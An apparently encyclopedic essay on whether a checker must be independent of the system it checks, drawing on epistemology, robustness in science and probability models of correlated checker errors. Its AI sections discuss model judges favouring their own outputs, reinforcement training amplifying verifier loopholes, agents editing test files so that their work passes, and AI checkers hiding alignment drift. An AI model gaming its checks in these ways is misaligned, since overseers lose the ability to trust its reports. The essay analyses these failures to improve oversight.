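# Independent Verification: Must a Checker Not Share the Dynamics of the System It Checks?

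## The claim and three meanings of "shared dynamics"

Independent verification means checking a result by a route that its producer does not control. Auditors, laboratory scientists, software testers and courts all rely on it, and many people hold the stronger view that a check without independence is hardly a check at all. On this view, an assessor of a machine or reasoner can rely only on a channel that the system's own dynamics do not govern, so a verifier built, informed or trained like the system will miss the system's errors. The claim has no single founder, and philosophers of knowledge, statisticians, control engineers, safety engineers and AI researchers have each arrived at some form of it.

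In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who is unsure when a train leaves and checks his memory of the departure time by picturing the page of the timetable. Wittgenstein objects that the remembered page cannot confirm the first memory unless the person has some way to test it. He compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. Justification, he writes, "consists in appealing to something independent".

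The passage belongs to the private language argument, which concerns whether a person could have a language that nobody else could understand. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* describes two ways the speaker of such a language might try to separate being right from seeming right. One is the appeal to memory, and Wittgenstein rejects both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* warns that every reading of the argument is controversial. The newspaper serves here only as an example, since Wittgenstein was not proposing a rule for auditors.

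Whether a check is independent depends on which error the checker is looking for. Suppose someone buys a second copy of a newspaper to check a story in the first. Both copies came off the same press and carry the same reporter's story, so comparing them can't reveal the reporter's mistakes. The comparison can reveal a printing error in the first copy, such as a smudge that turned a 3 into an 8.

The system under evaluation is the instrument, program, model or reasoner whose output someone is assessing, which in the example is the newspaper. The verifier is whatever issues a verdict on that output. Here it is the reader, but it could also be a test, a program or a model. The verification channel is the route by which evidence about the output reaches the verifier, here the second copy of the newspaper. However careful the reader is, he learns nothing about the story from the second copy, because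 the fault is in the channel. Phoning someone who saw the event would give him a better channel.

### How much a pass is worth

Probability theory offers a measure of what the newspaper buyer loses. Suppose a verifier passes an output. The likelihood ratio of that pass is the probability of a pass if the output is correct, divided by the probability of a pass if it is wrong. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

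odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | correct) / P(pass | wrong)

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, so the odds that any one answer is right are 4 to 1. An informative verifier that passes 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones has a likelihood ratio of 9, so a pass raises the odds to 36 to 1. It passes 740 answers, of which 720, or about 97%, are right. A verifier that merely repeats the system's own judgement passes all 1,000 answers. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so a passed answer is still right 80% of the time.

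Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) proved the same point for a novice who counts how many experts agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but a follower's agreement gives the novice no further reason to believe the guru. The result also holds for less obedient followers if they are "non-discriminating reflectors", Goldman's term for people who are as likely to go along with a false opinion as with a true one. A verifier that passes a random 60% of the system's 1,000 answers is also a non-discriminating reflector. It passes 480 right answers and 120 wrong ones, so a passed answer is right 80% of the time, the same rate as before the check.

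The follower is not conditionally independent of the guru. Two parties are conditionally independent if, once the truth is known, one party's verdict gives no further information about the other's. Their verdicts can still be related. For example, two good thermometers agree all day because both follow the temperature, and that agreement is harmless. The harmful agreement is the part that the truth doesn't explain.

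Under full conditional independence, a tester can measure the verifier's 10% pass rate for wrong answers on errors from any source and apply it to this system. Without full independence, the tester has to measure the rate on this system's own wrong answers, because a verifier that catches 90% of errors elsewhere may catch none of these. A check can still be useful without full independence. Goldman's proof shows that the novice gains something whenever the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

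David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument holds in general, and objects that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. At the least, knowing that someone only repeats what he heard does not settle how much evidence his repetition adds. A follower who chose his guru carefully, and would have left a worse one, adds a little evidence by staying. The formula allows for this, since such a follower is somewhat more likely to repeat a claim if it is true than if it is false. But an observer who knows only that one party copied the other cannot work out the likelihood ratio from that fact.

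### Models that check models

Much of the recent interest in the claim comes from how developers train and supervise language models. In pretraining, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until the model is good at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. Developers then train the model by reinforcement, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from people, from a second model trained to imitate people's ratings, or from a program that runs the model's code or compares its final answer with a known one.

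*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends compilers and test suites wherever they apply, because the eloquence of an output doesn't affect whether it passes a test. But a test suite can't grade the clarity of a manual. For such work, developers use a model as a judge, which is a language model that receives an output, usually with a rubric, and returns a grade. The handbook warns that judges are lenient with their own output and may grade the same text differently from one run to the next. Its rule is that "the maker and the checker must be separate".

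Overseers still rely on such judges, mostly because human reading time is limited while the volume of model output grows with computing power. Some tasks are also too difficult for the available reviewers to assess unaided. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods by which a weaker overseer supervises a more capable AI system. One such method is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

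### Shared input, shared origin and coupling

A verifier can share dynamics with a system in at least three ways, and they do different damage.

Shared input means that the verifier and the system rely on the same evidence or state. If a hospital files a scan under the wrong name, a second radiologist who reads the same file will confirm the first one's diagnosis of the wrong patient, however differently the two were trained. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out a similar problem in software. If an AI agent misreads a specification and writes a program from it, a second agent that reads the program and the builder's notes before writing tests can inherit the misreading, and its tests will then confirm it. The remedy is to give the verifier separate evidence. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a design for agents that operate ordinary computer applications, in which the verifier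 never sees the agent's reasoning or relies on its claim that a task is complete. Instead, the verifier examines new screenshots for visible signs that the intended change took place and that protected fields kept their values. The agent and verifier still share some input, so if the application displays "saved" when nothing was saved, the screen misleads both.

Shared origin means that verifier and system come from the same design, training data or weights. Two pupils who learned a wrong formula from the same teacher will mark each other's homework correct, even if they work in separate rooms. For language models, the clearest case is one model acting as both system and verifier. *Verification Mirage* (2026) isolated this effect using questions about medical images. Each verifier judged wrong answers from six models on five datasets, with the same prompt, in a fresh context and without being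 told which model had written the answer. The analysis accounted for some verifiers being more permissive overall and some errors being easier to accept. Models still had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer if it was their own. Every verifier saw the same material, so shared input cannot explain the difference.

Coupling means that the system can influence the verifier, or that developers train the system on the verifier's verdicts. It can create shared errors between a system and a verifier that had none at first. If a restaurant's hygiene inspector only ever opens the front refrigerator, that refrigerator will be spotless after some years, even if nobody planned to deceive anyone. Reinforcement training works on a model in much the same way. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with automatic verifiers, examines GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers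 to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The review notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. A loophole that rarely matters at the start of training can become a habit by the end. The review therefore recommends measuring verifier error on the model's own outputs as training proceeds, which the likelihood ratio requires anyway.

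A system can also influence its checker more directly. According to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), a program that checks outputs is reliable only if it runs correctly, its acceptance conditions represent the task, and the model in training cannot manipulate the checking mechanism. An agent with permission to edit the test files violates the last condition, even if the original tests were excellent and written by someone else.

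### Three versions of the claim

People who say that verification must be independent can mean three different things. In the strict version, a reliable verifier must share neither input nor origin with the system and must not be coupled to it. In the error version, the verifier only has to avoid failing on the same cases as the system. This is meant to prevent common-mode errors, which the system and verifier make on the same case for the same reason. The anchor version applies to the whole chain of checks, which must include some evidence that the system did not produce.

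Published statements favor different versions of the claim. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, ask for a verification channel "orthogonal to the generation signal", which restricts the route but not the verifier's ancestry. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls verification meaningful only against a standard independent of the thing verified, and it compares a model that tests its own code to a student marking his own homework. But it accepts a proof checker, or a tool that feeds a program many inputs to make it crash, because these test against something other than the model's expectations. This position is closer to the anchor version, and it would permit the model to run the tool itself.

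Simple cases show how the versions differ. A child multiplies 37 by 43, gets 1,591, and checks the answer by dividing 1,591 by 43. The same child does both calculations, with the same schooling and on the same sheet of paper. The check still catches most slips, because a slip in the multiplication seldom has a matching slip in the division. One such example refutes the strict version but not the error version. It is less clear whether it counts against the anchor version, since the child produces all the figures but not the rule of arithmetic that connects them.

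Separation does not guarantee different errors. Two programmers who have never met can both forget that 1900 was not a leap year, because the exception is easy to miss.

The three versions therefore require different evidence. A single reliable verifier that breaks the rule would refute the strict version. Testing the error version requires measuring how much the two parties' errors overlap, since they may share some errors but not others. Neither a counterexample nor a measurement of shared errors settles the anchor version. That requires either observing what happens when a whole chain of checks runs without outside input or proving what the verdicts alone can determine.

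### AI verifying AI

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), one of the fullest recent statements of the claim, models an economy in which AI agents do more and more of the work and people try to check it. A task counts as verifiable if checking it costs less than the budget for checks. For a human expert, this cost rises with the expert's wage and with the time it takes for the true outcome to become known, and it falls with experience. The model's central quantity, the measurability gap Δm, is the share of tasks that agents can perform cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Alignment, the degree to which agents' conduct fits human intent, erodes at the rate η × Δm, where η is how quickly unchecked agents drift. Human safety work and the values that models absorb from human data counteract this erosion.

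Firms then discover that AI can do the checking. The cost of verification becomes the lower of the human cost and the computing cost, and the computing cost approaches zero as computing power grows. More tasks fall within the budget, so the gap appears to close. But Catalini and colleagues argue that a checker with the same architecture as the agent has the same blind spots, and that one trained on the same data will probably accept the agent's plausible falsehoods. They represent this by multiplying η by a correlation penalty κ, which they set far above 1 for AI verification and leave out for human verification. They call the result a false confidence trap, in which the measured share of verified work looks stable while true alignment falls.

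The mechanism is coherent, but the conclusion depends on the size of κ, which the model assumes. If the drift term uses the measured gap, it becomes η × κ × Δm. If AI checking shrinks that gap from 0.4 to 0.1, drift gets worse only when κ is above 4. With a smaller penalty, flawed AI checks do better than human checks that nobody has the resources to make. The comparison also favors human checkers by giving them no penalty, although a human reviewer who relies on the agent's own summary shares the agent's input. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and reported more confidence in it.

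*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2025) reaches a much more hopeful result by modelling people and language models that criticise one another's statements. In the model, giving each false claim even a small chance of peer review moves the network to a state in which true claims dominate. This result depends on every false claim having that chance. A falsehood that every critic accepts for the same reason does not have it, even if more critics of the same kind are added.

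Although Catalini and colleagues describe the danger in terms of common architecture, the harm in their model comes from errors that coincide, so their argument supports the error version much better than the strict one. They exempt mathematical proofs and protein folding from the worry because people can confirm such answers with little effort, without understanding how the machine found them.

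## Whether a source can certify its own reliability

People trust their eyes, memory and reasoning, but it is hard to see how they could show that these are reliable without using them. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared the attempt to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. *Epistemic Circularity*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the man would say yes whether or not he was honest, so his answer is not evidence either way.

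Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examined the most natural defense of the senses, which is their track record. Suppose someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. An investigator looks, sees the goldfinch and marks the belief as correct. After many such cases, he finds that 97% of the beliefs were correct and concludes that sense perception is reliable. But he used his own eyes to check the beliefs. A camera would not help, because someone has to look at the photograph or read whatever instrument analyzes it. Asking other observers would not help either, because he has to hear their answers.

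Alston calls an argument epistemically circular if a person must rely on its conclusion in practice to have grounds for accepting its premises. An argument that the senses are reliable can have premises only about goldfinches and the like, but the investigator has no ground for accepting them unless he trusts the senses. The argument is not logically circular, because its conclusion does not appear among its premises. Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability needs a premise from that source. He thinks it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic.

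### The driver and her fuel gauge

Nobody has a substitute for perception, which makes it a special case. Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) moved the problem to an instrument that anyone could check. A driver named Roxanne has an accurate fuel gauge. She has no evidence that it is accurate, but she believes whatever it shows. One day she sets out to learn how good it is, and she reasons like this:

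1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right on this occasion.
4. (After many days and many different readings.) The gauge has been right every time.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne never looks in the tank. Her only evidence about the fuel is the gauge itself, so she would have found the same perfect record if the gauge had always read a quarter too high.

Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping and used it against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so she has a justified belief about the needle. The gauge is also reliable, so she has a justified belief about the tank. She does the rest by elementary logic and by generalizing from many cases. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that Roxanne can learn that her gauge is reliable just by reading it.

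In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the trouble extends well beyond reliabilism, to any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. He called this the problem of easy knowledge. In one of his examples, discussed in McBride's *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2017), Cohen's son wants a red table and worries that the one in the shop is a white table under red lights. Cohen replies that the table looks red, so it is red, and if it is red then it is not a white table under red lights. Each step seems fine, but the son has good reason to be dissatisfied, because his father's answer relies on the table's look, which is what he doubted he could trust in that shop.

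### Which step is at fault

Most philosophers agree that Roxanne's reasoning is flawed, but they disagree about which step is at fault. Cohen at first blamed the move from "the gauge reads full" to "the tank is full". He held that Roxanne has no right to any belief about the tank until she knows that the gauge works, so she cannot make even the first entry in her record. This diagnosis is simple and, for a fuel gauge, quite convincing. It is harder to accept for eyesight, because it would mean that people have no right to believe what they see until they know that their eyesight works.

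Vogel later blamed the last step, the inference from the gauge's perfect record to its reliability. He proposed that nobody can justify believing that a rule is reliable by applying that rule. Jonathan Weisberg also blamed this step, but for a different reason. He argued that the readings alone are no evidence that the gauge is accurate, and that they cannot become evidence through beliefs about the tank that are based only on the readings.

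There are two good objections to blaming the generalization. First, Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* describes a version of the case without a generalization. Suppose Roxanne knows in advance that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. She reads it once, believes it, infers that it was right on this occasion, and deduces that it is always right. This reasoning is no better than the original. Second, Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, finds it already absurd that Roxanne's kind of reasoning could establish even a single success. He adds that Vogel's rule, as worded, also forbids using the source for any belief that supports the conclusion. The rule therefore forbids the belief about the tank, where Cohen had earlier located the fault.

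By 2010 Cohen had changed his mind and held that no step is fallacious. He imagines testing his color vision by looking at colored cards that someone holds up across a room. Before he sees any card, he can suppose that the first one looks red, infer that it is red, and conclude that if the card looks red then it is red. He can do the same for every other color. So before he looks, he already has any reason the test could give him to think that the cards' apparent colors match their real ones, and looking teaches him only what color each card is.

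This explains why bootstrapping feels like wasted effort. But it implies that people have a reason, before any experience, to believe that things are the colors they look, even though that might have been false. Cohen admits that this has an air of "pulling the rabbit out of the hat", though he thinks any theory with fallible rules of inference has the same consequence. His diagnosis also fits eyesight better than the fuel gauge, since there may be a basic rule of reason that lets people take things to be as they look, but surely not one that lets them believe dials.

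Titelbaum himself locates the problem in the inquiry as a whole. He imagines a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, with true stories if he has any and convincing inventions if he has none, so he knows beforehand that he will hear nothing to the contrary. Even if every story is true, the king cannot gain a justified belief by ordering favorable evidence. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation. The investigator starts without justification for the hypothesis and knows that the inquiry cannot count against it, yet would count the inquiry as support if the hypothesis is true. Roxanne is in the king's position because she knows before the first reading that she will mark it as correct.

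This is the most useful diagnosis for designing checks. It rules out checks that could not have failed, but it does not require the verifier to have a different ancestry from the system or to be separate from it, so a check can satisfy it even if the two have much in common.

Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick developed theories on which a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Roxanne fails this test because she would trust a bad gauge too, at least if its error were steady. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman noted that someone whose eyesight failed at random would notice, because he would form a mass of inconsistent beliefs. Cohen similarly concedes that if the cards' colors had seemed to flicker, he would have had reason to doubt his eyes, so the absence of flickering is slight evidence that they are reliable. A source that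 checks itself can therefore reveal some of its erratic faults, but a constant error can go undetected every time.

### Why nobody can require independence everywhere

Roxanne could solve her problem with a dipstick, but if nobody could ever trust a source until another source had confirmed its reliability, nobody would know anything. Roxanne has to see the dipstick, so under this rule she would first have to check her eyes, and then check whatever she used to check them. People have only a few kinds of source, so the chain soon comes back to one they have already used. The ancient sceptics knew this as the problem of the criterion.

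Alston also objects that the rule stops at an arbitrary point. Suppose that seeing a tree in good light justifies the belief that a tree is there only if the viewer also justifiably believes that eyesight is reliable. One could equally demand a third belief, that eyesight backed by such a belief is reliable, and then a fourth. At some point a condition has to be sufficient simply because it holds, and Alston sees no reason not to accept this at the first step.

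Alston concludes that if seeing a tree is enough to justify believing it is there, absent special reasons for doubt, then the investigator at the kitchen window has justified premises, and his circular argument can justify its conclusion. The argument cannot persuade someone who really distrusts the senses, because that person would not accept its premises. Alston also holds that a person can justify any particular belief, but cannot justify every belief along with everything used to justify it.

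In 1993 Alston added that a crystal-ball gazer can also say that if her method is reliable, its record can show that it is. The circular argument may still leave an honest investigator with a justified belief. But people who ask about reliability usually want to separate good sources from bad ones, and the argument cannot do this because it is equally available to both.

Reliabilists can accept all of this. In their view, knowledge depends on whether the process that produced the belief is reliable, so a child can know that the dog is in the garden without any opinion about eyesight. Proving that one has knowledge is a separate achievement. Some reliabilists also deny that their theory ever endorsed Roxanne's reasoning. *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge* argues that the objection depends on too crude an idea of what "reliable" means. *Proper bootstrapping* (Douven and Kelp,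 2013) argues that modest restrictions, taken from an older debate in the philosophy of science, block the objection without banning bootstrapping completely.

Coherentists think that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the person's other beliefs, so no source has to come first. Steup (2019), in *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge*, defends a view with a similar structure, on which perceptual knowledge and knowledge that perception is reliable require each other. Steup holds that this dependence is harmless because the two arise together. It would be viciously circular if one had to come before the other. James Van Cleve objected that coherentism lets people reach beliefs about reliability by the same steps as Roxanne, except that all the beliefs involved become justified at once.

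The objection is fair if the coherent system contains only Roxanne's readings and what she infers from them, but it is weaker if the system contains much else. Roxanne also remembers how far she has driven since she last filled up, and she would notice if the engine died with the needle at "full". Either could have contradicted the gauge. The more ways her beliefs could have clashed, the more their agreement supports the gauge's reliability.

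A third response, associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein and Crispin Wright, is that people are entitled to take some things for granted without evidence. In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein compares these things to hinges, which must stay fixed for the door to turn. Wright (2011), in *Frictional coherentism?*, warns against requiring a person to get one warrant before getting another. Critics reply that Wright has shown only that people can't do without such assumptions, and that this isn't evidence that the assumptions are true.

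Whichever response is best, the strict version of the claim cannot hold for every source because of the regress. But the regress gives little reason to exempt the fuel gauge from independent checking. People have to trust something, which excuses them from independently checking a faculty they cannot replace, but they can easily replace a fuel gauge.

### Agreement between different processes

Titelbaum complains that philosophers recommend the dipstick as an "independent" check without explaining the word. Roxanne reads the gauge and the dipstick with the same eyes, and both respond to the same fuel. But the dipstick's reading does not depend on the gauge's float, wiring or needle, so a fault in one of those parts won't make the dipstick give the same wrong reading.

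William Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) made this idea the basis of a general account of how scientists distinguish what is real from artifacts of their methods. A result is robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. Each method may be unreliable, but different methods are unlikely to fail in the same way. Wimsatt also warned that results can look robust when they are not. Biologists had built a series of mathematical models of group selection, the process by which traits spread because they benefit groups, and in all of them it was a weak force. Michael Wade then showed that the models shared simplifying assumptions unfavorable to group selection. The models gave the same result because of those assumptions, and further models of the same kind would have given it too.

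The best-known example of robustness comes from Ian Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Under an electron microscope, blood platelets show small dark dots called dense bodies, which could be real structures or something the microscope produced. To find out which, researchers mounted platelets on a tiny metal grid with labelled squares, so that they could find the same spot again, and examined them under a fluorescence microscope. The electron microscope makes its image from electrons that pass through the specimen, while the fluorescence microscope collects light that the specimen gives off after absorbing other light. The dots appeared in the same places under both microscopes.

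Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two such different processes kept producing the same false pattern, which means that their agreement has a very high likelihood ratio. He supports this with a second argument, based on how the grid is made. People draw the grid at a large size, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. When they look through the microscope, they see the same labels that they drew. They know what is on the slide because they put it there, so the checks rest partly on knowledge that didn't come from the microscope.

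### When repetition is worth more than variety

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) showed that two positive results from different instruments are not always stronger evidence than two from the same one, though most scientists would conclude that they are. In their model, nobody knows for certain whether an instrument is reliable. A reliable instrument gives a positive result if the hypothesis is true and a negative one if it is false. An unreliable instrument gives positive results at random, at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on whether the hypothesis is true.

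Suppose that each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable one gives a positive result 10% of the time. The likelihood ratios for two positive results are then:

one instrument used twice: (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1²) / (0.8 × 0.1²) = 0.208 / 0.008 = 26

two independent instruments: (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1)² / (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.0784 / 0.0064 = 12.25

If the hypothesis began at even odds, its probability rises to 96% with one instrument and only 92% with two.

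This is because a repeated result is also evidence about the instrument. An unreliable instrument rarely gives a positive result, and it gives two in a row only once in a hundred tries. A reliable instrument is never wrong in this model, so two positives are a strong sign that the instrument is reliable. Starting from even odds on the hypothesis, the probability that the instrument is reliable rises from 20% to 56% after one positive result and to 93% after two. If two separate instruments each give one positive result, the probability that any given one is reliable is only 66%.

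In this simple form of the model, repetition has the advantage only if one instrument has less than a 50% chance of giving a positive result when the hypothesis is true. In the example that chance is 28%. If the instruments have a 60% chance of being reliable, that chance rises to 64%, and two instruments then do better than one, by 256 to 151.

The result also depends on how unreliable instruments behave. In the model, they give a new random result at each reading. But many bad instruments repeat the same error, as when a ruler that has lost its first centimeter gives the same wrong answer every time. François Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013), replaced the random instruments with ones that have a fixed bias. If an unreliable instrument in the example has a 10% chance of being stuck on "positive", a second reading from the same instrument adds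 nothing, and the likelihood ratio stays at 3.5, the value for a single reading. Two independent instruments still give 12.25.

Claveau's model supports variety when the choice is between complete independence and complete dependence. But he also considered partly dependent sources, and found that more independence does not always strengthen confirmation. For example, using the numbers above, two instruments might come from one factory that makes either only good instruments or only bad ones. If they are bad, each has a separate 10% chance of being stuck on "positive". Two positive results then have a likelihood ratio of 26, more than twice the ratio for two unrelated instruments. The common factory raises the chance that both are correctly positive from about 8% to 21%, while the chance that both are falsely positive rises only from 0.64% to 0.8%.

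This is a difficulty for the strict version, because a shared origin makes agreement more informative here. It doesn't raise the same difficulty for the error version, because the two instruments still seldom make the same mistake.

Barbara Osimani and Jürgen Landes, in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), modelled both kinds of instrument more realistically, with reliable instruments that sometimes err at random and biased ones that lean in one direction without being stuck there. Repetition can still confirm more than variety, but in a much smaller range of cases, and variety does better in most of the realistic ones. They also note that in the earlier model, a long unbroken run of positive results from one instrument never starts to look too good to be true. Landes's *Variety of Evidence* (2020) measured variety using entropy instead, and also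 found that varied evidence confirms more in many models but not in all. These replies support treating variety as a good rule of thumb rather than a universal law.

### What counts as independent evidence

Part of the dispute is about the word "independent". Jacob Stegenga and Tarun Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (2017), distinguish two meanings. Lines of evidence are ontically independent if they depend on different materials, assumptions or theories, as Hacking's microscopes do. Probabilistic independence concerns how the results vary together. People often infer probabilistic independence from ontic independence, and Stegenga and Menon show that this inference can fail badly. Ontically independent lines of evidence can even support a hypothesis less together than each does alone. For example, a blood test and a scan might each suggest cancer, while positives on both are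 typical of a harmless infection. A doctor who treats the two positives as stronger evidence of cancer than one will be misled, even though the methods have little physics in common.

Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) also rejects the usual probabilistic definitions and ties diversity to the rival explanations of a result. A new method adds something useful if it should give the same result when the favored explanation is true and a different result when some particular rival is true. For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water, and one possible explanation was that they were alive. So he looked at powdered glass and rock, which jiggled too. Brown used the same eyes and the same kind of microscope throughout, but he refuted the rival explanation by switching to particles that were not alive.

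On Schupbach's account, the platelet experiment was strong evidence against the explanation that electron imaging creates the dots. It was weaker evidence against faults in how the researchers had prepared the platelets, since both microscopes received the prepared specimen. Such faults are a serious worry in microscopy. For years, bacteriologists saw folded membranes called mesosomes in electron micrographs of bacteria, and many took them to be organelles. When other researchers later froze bacteria quickly instead of fixing them with chemicals, the mesosomes were largely gone. Most biologists now regard them as a product of the chemical preparation. More micrographs of chemically fixed cells would have kept showing mesosomes, no matter how many laboratories produced them.

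Schupbach's account explains these cases, and the second newspaper, better than a general requirement that checks be separate. Its weakness is that investigators can design checks only against rival explanations they have thought of. Using very different methods gives some protection against the explanations they have missed, which is a practical reason to value ontic independence even though it guarantees nothing.

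### Thermometers without a trusted standard

In all these examples the investigator could turn to some other method, but Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes scientists who had no better one. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they had to compare its volume with its temperature, which required a thermometer they already trusted. Eighteenth-century scientists could use melting ice and boiling water as fixed points, but mercury, alcohol and air thermometers set to agree at those two points disagreed in between.

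Jean-André De Luc tested thermometer fluids by mixing hot and cold water. Equal weights of water at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50, and mercury thermometers came closer to the calculated values than those filled with other fluids. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which nobody could test without a thermometer.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, a property he called comparability. A body has only one temperature at a time, so if a type of thermometer is accurate, two thermometers of that type in the same bath must agree. Regnault made mercury thermometers from different kinds of glass and calibrated them all at the same fixed points. At high temperatures they disagreed by several degrees, because the glass expands as well as the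 mercury, and different kinds of glass expand differently. He then filled air thermometers with air at different densities, and chose air because these agreed closely over a wide range.

Regnault had compared thermometers only with thermometers, much as Roxanne compared her gauge only with itself. But unlike her procedure, his could give a bad result, and it did for mercury. He got that result by varying the glass and the density, which should not affect the reading of an accurate thermometer.

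Regnault's case is a counterexample to the strict version. His instruments shared a design and sat in the same bath, yet comparing them exposed a fault when there was no trusted standard to check them against. The instruments were made of different kinds of glass, but the strict version requires much more separation than that.

Regnault showed that people can detect errors in measurements without a trusted measurement of the same quantity. If an anchor had to be such a measurement, the anchor version would fail. But it requires only some evidence that the system did not produce, and Regnault had that. Ice and steam fixed two points on every thermometer's scale, and the bath heated all the thermometers regardless of their readings. So his work refutes the strict version but not this weaker form of the anchor version.

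Regnault's comparisons could also reject an instrument but could not certify one. Disagreement among the mercury thermometers proved that at least one was wrong, but the air thermometers would still have agreed if they all shared the same error. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, went on to use a theory of heat to define temperature independently of any particular substance. From the 1850s he and James Joule used experiments on flowing gases to estimate how far the air thermometer departed from that scale. They found a small departure that Regnault's comparisons had not revealed.

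## How shared errors reduce what a check is worth

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a checker catches 90% of the errors. Ten wrong answers get through. If half of the errors instead lie in a blind spot that the checker shares with the system, the checker accepts all 50 of them. It still catches 90% of the other 50, so 5 of those get through, and the total rises from 10 to 55.

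A second checker with unrelated errors would cut the 55 to about 5. But a second checker with the same blind spot, otherwise independent of the first, removes only 4.5 of the 5 ordinary errors on average and leaves 50.5. A third leaves 50.05. If a share b of the errors lies in the common blind spot, and each checker misses a share m of the others, then k checkers in a row leave

share of errors left = b + (1 − b) × mᵏ

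Adding similar checkers shrinks the last term toward zero but does not lower the floor, b.

The floor also limits how much evidence a unanimous pass can provide. If the checkers pass every correct answer, the likelihood ratio of a unanimous pass cannot exceed 1/b, which is 2 in this example. The odds that an answer is right start at 9 to 1, so a unanimous pass can raise them to at most 18 to 1. Without the blind spot, passes from two checkers would raise them to 900 to 1.

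Adding checkers can make a passed answer less likely to be right. Suppose each checker also rejects 5% of correct answers, and an answer has to pass them all. The odds that a passed answer is right are 15.5 to 1 after one checker, 16.1 to 1 after two and 15.4 to 1 after three. Almost every wrong answer that reaches the third checker is in the checkers' shared blind spot, so the third checker mostly rejects correct answers.

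The checker in the example catches only 45 of this system's 100 errors, and tests on a different system might never reveal that shortfall. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a model judge's error rates can depend on what it reads, so rates measured on one agent do not in general carry over to another.

A verifier can have a blind spot without sharing any bias with the system it checks. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that a verifier that approves everything misses every error. A strong system's mistakes can also be too subtle for a weaker verifier to catch, so the blind spot may grow as the system improves. Training the verifier separately from the system helps with neither problem.

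### False agreement between two judges

Most errors do not divide neatly into a blind spot and the rest. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a more general measure. Two judges assess the same claims. Of the false claims, judge 1 accepts a share p₁, judge 2 accepts a share p₂, and both accept a share FA, called the false agreement. An overseer who investigates only disagreements never looks at the false claims that both judges accept.

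The formula for false agreement takes a few lines. Let E₁ equal 1 when judge 1 accepts a false claim and 0 when he rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for judge 2. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is FA. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is FA − p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a quantity that equals 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

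FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The term p₁p₂ is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the rest is the overlap due to correlation. In the blind-spot example, each checker misses 55% of the errors and both miss 50.5%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.82. If one judge accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent, but even a correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%.

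Errors can correlate simply because some claims are harder for everyone, as Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 for separately written programs.

The error rates alone set limits on the overlap, known as the Fréchet bounds after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

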